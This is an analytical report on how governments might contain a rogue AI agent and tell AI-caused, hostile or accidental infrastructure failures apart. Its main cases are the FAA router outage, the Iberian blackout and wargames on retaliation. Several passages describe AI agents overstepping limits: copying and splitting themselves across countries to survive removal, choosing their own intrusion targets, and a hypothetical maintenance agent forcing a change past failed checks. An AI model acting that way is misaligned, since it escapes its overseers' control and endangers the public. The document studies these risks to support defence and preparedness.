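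Another option is to shut down as much of the internet as possible. The networks that make up the internet constantly announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their announcements at the same time, nearly everything would become unreachable, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. The US government has more influence over the domain name system. Twelve organisations operate the servers at the top of it, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and software can use numerical addresses instead of names.

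Physically disconnecting the whole internet is not feasible. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, the buildings where networks join, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest would continue through private links and satellites. Hospitals, banks and traffic systems would lose their connections along with the rogue system. The system would remain on thousands of machines, and the people trying to remove it could no longer use the internet to organise the work.

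The remaining option is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces a burst of energy that can burn out electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong field over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or about 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Even then the result is uncertain, because large data centres may be well shielded. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may have similar protection. The power grid that people depend on is exposed. The explosions would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might respond with nuclear weapons. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

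If a government tried several of these, he suggests releasing the AI tools first and restricting the internet afterwards, which makes sense because the tools need the network to spread. He reasoned from published engineering studies and assumed an extremely capable opponent. A less capable agent might well be unable to operate without domain names. Smith and colleagues reported that the players in RAND's exercise, who faced a rogue agent that had already spread widely, also thought it might be nearly impossible to counter.

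### Plans for losing control

If the last resorts are this poor, acting early matters a great deal, but few organisations have decided in advance when they would act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no shared understanding of which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the warning signs would be. Developers' published safety frameworks gave no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments relied mostly on the developers' own testing and monitoring, which few outsiders had checked.

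The study recommends an agreed definition, regular drills, tracking of computing resources, and perhaps a legal duty to report incidents. Tracking and reporting would help answer the questions in the table above because a government would know which companies run large models, and where. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the kind of threshold that Somani and colleagues found missing, but it covers only that company's own work and does not specify when the company should call for outside help.

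Gruetzemacher uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is useful only if control can be regained. Otherwise, people have to make changes beforehand so that recovery becomes possible. For example, a power station could have a manual shutdown control that no software can override.

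He then divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, many AI systems might compete for electricity so fast that people can't intervene. Disconnecting the systems from each other ends the problem, so he recommends an automatic circuit breaker, like the rule that halts stock trading when prices fall too quickly. In an adversarial case, the system works against the people trying to stop it. They need a series of increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. They start by isolating systems within a single data centre, then cut networks and close whole computing regions, and finally shut down power and industry. This last step could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for the highest political authority and for threats that officials have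 verified with extreme confidence.

Knowing that an AI system caused the harm is not enough to decide how to shut it down. The choice of tool also depends on whether the system is an adversary or the harm was an accident, and the framework sets aside the question of how anyone would verify this. If officials mistake an adversary for an accident, they reconnect a system that now knows more than it did before. If they mistake an accident for an adversary, they may keep a country's networks off for weeks to contain a problem that ended when the connection broke.

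### When the diagnosis is wrong

Suppose a blackout follows an intrusion by an agent built on a well-known commercial model, and the government orders the developer to switch the model off. The attack ends if nobody was directing the agent and it has left no copies. But if a foreign military unit was directing it, the unit will change to another model. This may not take long, as Hugging Face's investigators found when they had to change models.

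Something similar happened inside OpenAI in August 2026, for innocent reasons, when the company moved its Astra models into more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to them fell by 59.2 percent. People used whatever was available, so other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra had lost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

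Closing an attacker's account is still worthwhile, because it slows the attacker and may expose other accounts. The main danger is that the government then believes the incident is over and sends its crews home. Switching off a whole model also takes it away from the hospitals, utilities and security teams that use it, possibly in the middle of the attack.

The opposite mistake is to strike a state when nobody there was directing the agent. The strike leaves copies in other countries running, and the victim may lose the help of the government it most needs to work with. That government can order a data centre on its soil to disconnect, and local companies hold the logs. Vermeer argues that if unilateral measures are unlikely to work worldwide, a government would have to depend on fast action coordinated with others. A country that has just lost its power grid to a retaliatory attack will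 probably not lend its engineers. It may also interpret a request to shut down its networks as preparation for the next strike, even if the request arrives on a line set up for AI incidents.

A developer who shuts down a model by mistake can restart it the same afternoon, which is a reason to try a shutdown before any retaliation if the agent depends on machines that somebody can identify. The shutdown may also help investigators determine the cause of the attack. If the commands to the grid stop when the model stops and do not return, a human attacker with other tools is a less likely cause. If they resume within a day through a different model, somebody is probably choosing the tools. This evidence is imperfect, because a patient attacker might wait a month to mislead investigators, and a dormant copy of the model might become active later.

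### A military agent that exceeds its orders

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe a case in which a state and an AI system are both the cause of an attack. In this case, fully autonomous agents plan and carry out cyber operations for a government. Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water because threatening those services is an effective way to coerce an enemy. They also expect states to deploy the agents before testing is complete because rivals are doing the same.

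An uncontrolled tank eventually runs out of fuel, but software has no such limit. An agent could copy itself to other networks, either because its makers designed it to or because copying helped it finish its task. It could also split its model across machines in several countries, with spares, so that the remaining machines could replace any part that defenders removed. Defenders would have to find every part and might never be sure they had.

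When Dubber and Lazar wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They thought AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack except the last, in which the agent decides for itself what to do with the access it has gained. Since then, in the Hugging Face intrusion, agents have chosen their own targets inside another company's systems. Dubber and Lazar's argument is weaker on spreading a large model around the world. To show that defenders would miss the copying, they cite thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks unnoticed. But while stolen files need only disk space, a working model needs fast chips for hours at a time, and the owner of those chips may notice. They concede that a model spread over distant machines would be slow, and expect engineers to overcome this within a few years.

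Suppose the military agent on the mapping mission described earlier has copied itself through a neighbouring country's power companies and is opening breakers. Its government says it has lost control of the agent. The neighbour has a legal claim against that government but also needs its help. The agent's makers have the weights, which analysts could use to work out how to recognise copies. The makers also know which software flaws the agent uses to spread, where it reports, and whether it obeys a command to stop.

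They may be reluctant to share any of this. Dubber and Lazar note that disclosing a flaw destroys its value as a weapon, which is one reason they doubt that a treaty could ban such agents. They also warn that a government could give an agent to a proxy group to hide its own role. If that happened, the government might not have the information to share.

The neighbour can ask the government to stop the agent before deciding whether the government really lost control of it. If the government never lost control, it can end the attack and still call it an accident. If it did, the request may get its engineers on the phone. Compensation and sanctions can wait until power is restored.

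Retaliation could set off further attacks by some agents. Dubber and Lazar think that small states without nuclear weapons may be tempted to build a "cyber dead hand", an agent that attacks on its own if its government is destroyed or cut off from the network. In Control Room, by contrast, OpenAI's engines stop when they lose contact with the centre. A military agent could have a similar safeguard, such as a permission that expires unless headquarters renews it every few days. Stuxnet contained a date after which it stopped spreading. But a commander who expects the enemy to cut the agent's communications on the first day of a war has a reason to leave that safeguard out. A country considering retaliation can't tell from outside which design it is facing, and would need to find out before it bombed a command centre or cut the other country's data links.

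## Repairing an accident

Most power cuts and network failures are accidents. They call for repair in a broad sense, and neither retaliation nor a kill switch helps. Engineers have to find the fault and correct it everywhere it exists, because the same part or setting is usually used in many other places. Who pays depends on regulators, courts or the contract. Managers have to change the procedure that allowed the fault, because otherwise the next routine job may reintroduce it.

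A government that thinks it is under attack has its staff look for an intruder, reset passwords, watch for a second strike and ask which enemy would gain. If the cause was a bad setting, they find no intruder, and other machines with the same setting stay unfixed. Responding to an attack overlaps somewhat with repairing an accident, since engineers also close whatever hole a real attacker used, but a router can flood its own network without having a hole that an outsider could use.

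### The flight stoppage of 13 November 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, radar and radio signals at US air traffic control centres became unreliable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures from every US airport at 3:54 Eastern time and allowed them again at 8:15, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. It was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely.

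The problem affected 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, though some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, the FAA said in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the stop. Over three days, cancellations passed 18,000 and disrupted travel for more than 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. The reason for grounding the planes didn't depend on the cause of the problem, because controllers who can't trust their radar should not accept more traffic.

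There were reasons to suspect something worse than a fault. Microsoft had suffered a worldwide outage the day before. Three days before the stop, the FAA had extended SMART, an AI tool that recommends changes to routes and schedules, to all 22 centres. Thompson notes in *DHS Chief Says FAA Outage Shows No Sign of Attack* that more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the agency in October to suspend it. When reporters asked about the tool, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said officials were looking at it. Its maker denied any involvement, and the FAA said the tool only gives advice, which specialists review.

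A reporter then asked Mullin whether he could be 100 percent certain that neither a cyberattack nor a rogue AI had caused the outage. He answered that nothing was completely certain but that the failure appeared "mechanically driven", according to The Tribune's *No evidence of cyberattack or rogue AI in FAA outage*. Khaleej Times' *US lifts nationwide airport ground stop, cites old equipment, not cyberattack* (2026) also quotes him as saying there was "actually no cyberattack", although he added that security agencies were still checking. The cautious answer was better because investigators had barely started.

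Technicians had meanwhile traced the flood of data to two sites, a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar station in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris, the contractor that owns and runs the network, had been installing a new router at El Dorado that day and had replaced one at Amarillo about three weeks earlier. The network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than its older equipment could handle. When L3Harris blocked both sites, the network stabilized. Investigators now knew where the flood came from, but they still didn't know why it had started, since an intruder who controlled a router could have caused the same flood.

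### The router and the dispute over it

FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the preliminary explanation that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. An L3Harris technician tried to install the El Dorado router on 21 October and gave up. He came back on 13 November and had trouble again. He didn't know that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and the router began flooding the network over a backup copper line.

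Bedford compared the result to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a system with requests, except that this one came from inside. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* adds that the flood came from multicasting, which sends one message to many recipients at once, and that this feature was on by default and the site did not need it.

The companies and officials involved agree on much of this, but their accounts point to different repairs. L3Harris published its explanation the night before Bedford testified, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave his to the Senate the day after. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* describes an internal analysis by Cisco, which made the older routers.

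| Who | Explanation | Repair it points to |
|---|---|---|
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a line upgrade made it worse | A manufacturer changes its software |
| Bedford | A bad installation on a faulty line exposed a weakness in the network's design | Fix the design and look for similar flaws |
| Duffy | L3Harris configured the router wrongly and monitored the network badly | Supervise the contractor more closely |
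| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router | The router worked as the installer had configured it | None to the router |
| Cisco | L3Harris used routers with the broadcasting feature switched on in the wrong part of the network | Keep the feature away from the network's edge |

When two devices work together only if they are set up correctly, the installer calls a failure "incompatibility" and the manufacturer calls it "misconfiguration." The choice of word matters mostly because it affects who pays. Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate whether L3Harris had broken its contract, misrepresented facts or submitted false claims, and to audit the FAA's own supervision.

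The company under suspicion holds much of the evidence. Duffy told senators that L3Harris would not hand over its logs from that day. The company replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. Both statements could be true if officials could read the logs there but not take them away. FAA staff were also examining the equipment in an L3Harris laboratory, and Bedford said the agency had been unable to interview the technician.

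Bedford asked Congress to stop "the blame game" and get on with the repair. That was good advice for the first evening, when blocking two sites was enough. It is less helpful for a permanent repair, which depends on the cause. A manufacturer's software update will not improve the monitoring, and closer supervision of L3Harris will not change the design of the network.

### Correcting the other routers

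The FAA switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution and then stopped installing new ones. *FAA router rollout paused as senators press for safety testing* (Silverman, 2026) describes a letter in which 13 senators wrote that L3Harris planned to convert 3,648 routers and had 69 in operation. They asked the FAA not to resume installation until it had tested the devices under more realistic conditions, obtained an outside check of the results, and shown that backups would take over and that technicians could undo a failed installation.

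Sixty-eight earlier installations had caused no trouble, which reassured officials. But if each installation had an independent 1 percent chance of setting off a flood, the chance of 68 clean ones would be 0.99 to the power of 68, or about 50 percent. The same rate would produce about 36 floods over the 3,579 conversions still to come. The actual risk depends on a faulty line, a copper backup and the wrong setting occurring together, so it is not a fixed percentage. A laboratory test with healthy lines could miss that combination every time.

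The procedures also need repair. Duffy said L3Harris was doing the work on a busy Friday afternoon because his department had thought the site too remote to have much effect on national air traffic. The FAA usually does maintenance at night at its major centres and by day at remote sites, a practice it is reconsidering.

The FAA had a similar warning in 2009, when L3Harris's predecessor, Harris, installed a misconfigured replacement router, according to eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*. Engineers noticed a problem within eight minutes, but alarms that should have reported overloaded processors did not go off, and maintenance elsewhere made the cause harder to find. Detection was a problem again in 2026, when Cisco found that L3Harris had been slow to detect the instability. Someone looking for a foreign intruder would have little reason to read the 2009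 report.

### What silence is worth

On the first evening, President Trump and Mullin both argued that an attack was unlikely because nobody had claimed responsibility. RedState (2026) reported the president's argument, citing a Fox News reporter. Mullin added that officials had picked up no "chatter" and seen no "footprints" of an intruder.

Silence after an incident is evidence against the involvement of a group that wants attention. Suppose officials start with a 10 percent suspicion of a terrorist group that would claim its attacks within hours 70 percent of the time. If those hours pass without a claim, their suspicion should fall to about 3 percent. Silence is much weaker evidence against a state that attacks covertly. If such a state would keep quiet 95 percent of the time, a 10 percent suspicion should fall only to about 9.5 percent. Russia has denied responsibility for the Polish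 attacks even after several governments blamed it.

If nobody claims responsibility for an incident, that is not evidence against an AI having caused it, because perhaps nobody knows enough to claim it. Hugging Face published an account of an intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that its agents had carried it out. If anything, silence makes an AI-caused incident slightly more likely, because it rules out some other explanations.

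The lack of any trace of an intruder is a better argument against an attack, but after only a few hours it may just mean that nobody has looked in the right place. A stronger reason to doubt a remote attack was that the air traffic network has no connection to the internet, as Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* points out. An attacker would have needed an insider or equipment compromised before delivery. By December, the explanation for the flood was detailed enough that little remained to attribute to an attacker.

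### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. People immediately talked of a cyberattack, and Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, declined to rule out any hypothesis. The next day Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, said it had found no sign of an intrusion, while a judge at Spain's National Court opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage.

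ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, who finished their work in March 2026. Their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the collapse to a combination of faults in voltage control. Long power lines push voltage up when they carry little current. Generators and large coils can pull it down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Some conventional plants did not control voltage as the rules required. Staff had to switch the coils by hand, and only about 58 percent of the coils' capacity was connected at 12:32.

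Then generators began to disconnect. A loss of 355 megawatts near Granada at 12:32:57 removed more absorption and raised the voltage further. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later and 928 a second after that, and by 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. The grid's automatic defence cut off customers, which helps when power is short but doesn't fix high voltage. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

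ENTSO-E recommends better voltage control, corrected settings on the equipment that disconnects generators, and closer monitoring of oscillations. Changing passwords across the Spanish grid would not have fixed any of these faults. The repair involves many plants, their owners and the rules they work under, because the blackout had no single broken part to replace.

### Why a fault and an attack can look the same

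Grid batteries earn money by steadying the frequency, which in Europe should stay near 50 cycles per second. They discharge when demand exceeds supply and the frequency falls, and charge when it rises. Hundreds of them follow the same frequency, so they charge and discharge together. Rafael Narezzi, who runs the security firm Centrii, says in Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* that a battery switching from charging at full power to discharging at full power in under a second is doing what its owner is paid for. Operators who see only the frequency can't tell whether an intruder ordered the change.

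Narezzi suggests looking at when batteries charge and discharge. A healthy battery counteracts a disturbance, whereas hijacked ones would amplify it by charging when the grid is short of power and discharging when it has too much. This distinguishes harmful from useful behaviour, but it doesn't establish intent. Before the Spanish grid collapsed, it was oscillating 0.63 times a second, so each cycle took about 1.6 seconds. A battery that responded half a cycle late, or about 0.8 seconds, would amplify the oscillation. A software update that slowed every controller by that much would produce the pattern Narezzi expects from an attacker.

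Centrii estimates that 400 units, about 29 percent of Britain's batteries, would be enough to cause a national blackout. They would have a combined capacity of roughly 1.9 gigawatts, and Narezzi estimates that the British grid can absorb a sudden loss of 1.8. A few cloud platforms control many batteries for different owners, so one stolen login might be enough to cause a blackout, but so might one bad update. These estimates deserve caution because nobody has yet carried out such an attack, and because Centrii's analysis also suggests that as few as 11 to 21 units could destabilise a regional grid, without reconciling the two figures.

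### What separates them

Command logs record which instructions reached the equipment and which account sent them. If 400 batteries charge at the wrong moment and the logs contain no command to do so, engineers should look at the program inside the controllers. If a command came from an employee's account while that employee was asleep, they should look for an intruder. These logs usually belong to the manufacturer and the platform rather than the grid operator, and Narezzi thinks an investigator might have to get them from a dozen companies. Some records never existed. Owners of the plants that tripped first in Spain told investigators they had no recordings, so the panel had to estimate what set off the cascade.

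The Spanish government reported in June 2025 that it had found no evidence of an attack, so Narezzi is too harsh in saying that Spain needed eleven months to rule one out. The panel took eleven months to explain the blackout, which is a harder task.

The configuration history records who changed which setting, when, and with whose approval. Engineers can compare a device's settings with the last approved copy, and an unrecorded difference is suspicious. But hurried technicians also forget to record changes, and an intruder with an engineer's password may leave a tidy record, so the history is not conclusive. At El Dorado, the history included a failed attempt three weeks earlier by an experienced man doing his normal job, which fits an accident much better than sabotage.

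Failures at several sites can also help investigators find the cause, once they know what the sites have in common. The El Dorado and Amarillo stations had the same contractor and the same new routers, which could explain why they flooded a network on the same afternoon, even though two stations in different states doing so looks coordinated. A shared defect is less likely when the sites that fail together have different owners, equipment and maintenance crews. Engineers can also reproduce the failure in a laboratory with the same router, settings and damaged line. If the flood starts without anyone sending a command, the failure can be explained without an attacker, although somebody could still have arranged the conditions on purpose.

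An AI agent that does maintenance would make these records harder to interpret. If an agent had installed the El Dorado router and, after two failures, forced the configuration through to finish its task, the logs would show an authorised account doing authorised work. Blocking the router would stop the flood, but operators would also need to correct every copy of the agent that had permission to override a failed check.

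### Reasons to prefer one answer

An operator that neglected its equipment may prefer to blame a failure on an attack, because a victim gets more sympathy than a careless company. Insurance can create the opposite incentive. After NotPetya, insurers refused to pay the food company Mondelez and the drug company Merck on the ground that their policies excluded acts of war, which gave both companies a reason to argue that the attack was not an act of war. A government may call an attack an accident to avoid pressure to retaliate, or to hide how far an intruder got.

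Officials can also prefer one explanation for an accident to another. The day before the flight stoppage, Duffy and the White House had formally asked Congress for $30 billion to modernise air traffic control. On the first evening of the stoppage, Duffy blamed old hardware and asked whether Americans wanted Congress to pay for new equipment, and he soon raised the request to $50 billion. Trump called Congress's new willingness to provide the money a "silver lining", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026). Duffy's explanation was partly right, because old routers did collapse, but under traffic that came from a new one.

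The Iberian panel had some protection against such pressures. The experts who led it came from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not affected, and its report leaves liability to national authorities. An engineer may be more willing to admit a wrong setting to people who can't fine the company. But somebody else then has to assign responsibility, possibly years later.

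### When a real attack passes for a fault

The opposite error is to treat a real attack as an accident, repairing the damage and doing nothing more. The intruder keeps their access, learns which commands work, and can return when an outage would do more harm. Staff at the second Polish heating plant had already attributed their stoppage to an engineer's mistake when CERT Polska decided to investigate further.

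Stuxnet's makers relied on the sabotage being mistaken for an accident. Their program changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Iranian engineers removed around a thousand centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, months before a security firm in Belarus discovered the program. The same infected system then controlled each replacement. A single broken centrifuge was unremarkable, so the engineers' best clue was that far more were failing than usual.

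An operator can guard against this without delaying the repair. It can keep the old parts and logs, and record whether investigators found evidence of an accident or merely failed to find an intruder. Then if another transformer of the same type burns out within the year, somebody can compare the two.

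## Could blaming a rival state for an AI-caused incident lead to war?

Mistaking an AI-caused incident for a rival's attack could be worse than mistaking an attack for a fault, because two countries might fight over something that neither government ordered. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. An AI system can do grave damage that nobody ordered.
2. The victim will suspect a rival state first.
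3. The truth will not come out, or the victim will not believe it, in time.
4. The victim will retaliate forcefully.
5. The rival will answer in kind.

War requires all five premises to be true. If each has a 50 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is about 3 percent (0.5⁵). At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent. A military crisis may make every premise somewhat more likely, which would make war much more likely.

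Stanford FSI's *We Aren't Clashing into a Cyber Pearl Harbor* makes a version of this argument that doesn't involve AI. It compares a misread cyber incident to the 1914 assassination in Sarajevo, which led to a world war through alliance obligations, failed diplomacy and public pressure. This opinion piece argues mostly by analogy, but researchers have tested some of its claims about the public.

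### Damage that nobody ordered

The Hugging Face intrusion showed that an AI system can attack an outside organisation on its own. It is less clear whether such a system can do grave damage, because the agents involved appear to have avoided destroying anything.

In Balassone and colleagues' experiment, even agents told to attack never overcame the well-separated network. Many real utilities are easier targets, as the exposed Siemens controllers show. An attack on one small waterworks would not start a war, but an agent that found the same default password at hundreds of them might do serious harm. An agent that does maintenance for a grid operator would already have access.

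### Whom the victim suspects

On the night of 26 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, more than 100,000 people in San Diego and Orange counties lost power for about 100 minutes. According to Geo News' *Mysterious blackout hits California as Iran Cyber-attacks fears grow*, unnamed cybersecurity experts found the timing suspicious. The article also mentioned both an FBI warning about possible Iranian drone strikes on the West Coast and cyberattacks that Handala, an Iran-linked hacking group, had claimed. It did not report that Handala had claimed responsibility for the blackout. The utility was still investigating and had given no cause.

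The timing was weak evidence that Iran caused the blackout. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ordinary faults cause 50 blackouts of this size across the country each year. About six of them would fall in any six weeks of war. If Iran caused one more in those weeks, the chance that a particular blackout was Iran's would be about one in seven. During a long war, every outage will seem suspiciously timed. Geo News quoted no official who blamed Iran, so the blackout is much better evidence of how quickly people name a suspect than of what a government would do.

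In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that somebody had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States, as the nuclear policy scholar James Acton recounts in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*. He expects this to happen again, because a state that finds malware in its most sensitive systems during a confrontation may feel it has to assume that its opponent put it there.

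Outside a crisis, people are slower to suspect a rival. Staff at the second Polish heating plant blamed an engineer, and US officials played down the idea of an attack within hours of the November 2026 flight stoppage. The assumption that people will suspect a rival is therefore safe mainly when a confrontation has already begun.

### When the truth comes out

After Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, it took five days for the public to learn whose AI agents were responsible, even though both companies were willing to talk. Stanford FSI proposes a 72-hour pause before allies invoke collective defence over a cyber incident. A pause that began with Hugging Face's disclosure would have ended two days before the public found out.

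The victim also has to believe the explanation. Suppose an agent from a Chinese laboratory blacks out part of the US grid, and Beijing says the laboratory lost control of it. A government that had ordered the attack might say the same. If an innocent government would offer this explanation 90 percent of the time and a guilty one 60 percent of the time, an American official who started with even odds should be only 60 percent sure it was an accident. Beijing could strengthen its case by handing over the agent's logs or letting foreign engineers examine the laboratory's machines, but it may consider these secret.

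Competing stories would make this harder. After the United States accused China of the Volt Typhoon intrusions, a Chinese government agency published a report calling them an American false flag. According to the Stanford essay, each population would likely believe its own government in such a dispute. A leader who privately accepted that the blackout was an accident might still have to persuade an angry public.

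### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

AI can also corrupt the evidence itself. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

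Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials re-examined the report, found the error and stopped the operation.

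One anonymous source told CNN that, in their opinion, the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an armed boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. Nobody can say whether China would have used force.

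There was no attack in this case, so nobody blamed the wrong attacker. But an analyst investigating a blackout could make the same mistake by asking a chatbot which attacker's tools the malware resembles. The standard format would again make the answer look checked. If analysts at two agencies asked the same model and got the same wrong name, their agreement might even look like corroboration. A source quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". The Maritime Executive adds that, according to CNN's sources, errors like the one in this case had happened before and the services had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets.

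Shen Yi of Fudan University told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the two countries need ways to keep technical failures from becoming security crises, and that they can do this without having to share algorithms or military models. In this case, though, an ordinary check inside the US military prevented the boarding, and it came very late.

### What the public would support

Leaders consider public opinion when they decide whether to retaliate. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested American opinion in a survey experiment published in 2019. Slides from a 2018 talk by Schneider, hosted by NSI (2018), show a design with nine versions of an attack on a US power plant. The weapon was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and the result was economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout. Comparing versions with the same result isolates the effect of the weapon.

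If an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes when it was a cyberattack, 55 percent when it was conventional and 62 percent when it was nuclear, according to a summary of the study published on the political science site Good Authority. The number of deaths was the same, so people seem to find a cyberattack less provocative in itself. Still, a president could feel pressure to retaliate without majority support.

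*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment in which Americans judged invented cyberattacks whose features varied at random. Respondents generally supported answering a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but favoured harsher measures as deaths and economic damage rose. They also wanted harsher retaliation against terrorist groups and state agencies than against individuals or civilian hackers. Blaming a state for an accident would therefore increase public support for a severe response, even if the damage were the same.

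*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* describes an experiment in which 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched fictional television reports of attacks on infrastructure. Only cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, which the researchers traced to anger.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion*, the study closest to the problem of misattribution, varied how certain the attribution was for 2,025 American respondents. They were less willing to retaliate when the attribution was less certain, but the effect depended on the suspect. Respondents gave the benefit of the doubt more readily to allies than to rivals, so uncertainty restrained them less when the suspect was a rival.

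### What officials do in wargames

Survey respondents bear no responsibility for their answers and have no advisers to warn them about the consequences. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran three wargames in which experts from government, industry and universities played the president's senior advisers. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) reports how the participants answered when the organisers asked them at the end whether the United States was at war.

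| Suspected state | Target | Deaths | Confidence in the attribution | Said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Electricity grid, in winter | A few, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Chicago's drinking water | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | All but one (89 percent) |

In the Russia game, one security firm blamed the Russian government while another blamed hacktivists, possibly in Romania. The National Security Agency had not yet reached a conclusion. Some players wanted to accuse Moscow anyway, and one said they should be "willing to jump the gun". Others thought they could do little that day, and doubted that allies would support force on such evidence. Players discussed only limited military steps, such as sending more troops to Poland or attacking Russian mercenaries in Africa. In the Iran game, players went straight to military strikes,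 and some proposed overthrowing the government.

Harding thinks doubt about the attacker held the players back, and the players' own words support her. But it's unclear how much, because the game with certain attribution also had the most deaths and the weakest opponent. Fear of a world war also restrained players in the Russia and China games. CSIS would like to run 30 to 40 more games to separate these effects. Being "at war" also didn't necessarily mean being at war over the cyberattack, because the Russia scenario included a renewed offensive in Ukraine, and the China scenario included a quarantine of Taiwan and attacks on US military communications.

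Few players asked what the attacker intended. When the organisers raised the question, most said intent did not matter. The player acting as chief of staff argued that anyone who puts lye in drinking water knows people will die. A government that took this view might punish a country for an AI agent that escaped from one of its laboratories, even if it accepted that nobody meant harm.

The time needed to prepare an attack was one source of restraint. A cyber expert in the Russia game said that preparing an attack on Russian infrastructure would probably take weeks, which frustrated the other players. Investigators could learn a great deal in that time. A government with attacks ready in advance, or with AI agents that could prepare them in hours, would lose the unintended protection of that delay.

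In 2023, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published the results of a larger wargame on nuclear decisions, with 580 players. Teams led a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some had a cyber weapon that could reach the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable, and others faced both conditions or neither. Players who feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but some gave launch authority to lower commanders or to machines. The cyber weapon was the greater concern, because players' confidence in it encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces.

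These results count against the simplest version of the argument, in which frightened leaders strike at whoever they suspect. The results suggest that false certainty is more dangerous than doubt, so a persuasive but wrong intelligence report could do more harm than no report.

None of these surveys or games included an incident that an AI system had caused on its own. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did, but none of its participants played China.

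### Three explosions and what people made of them

Governments have faced similar decisions after explosions that they could easily take for attacks.

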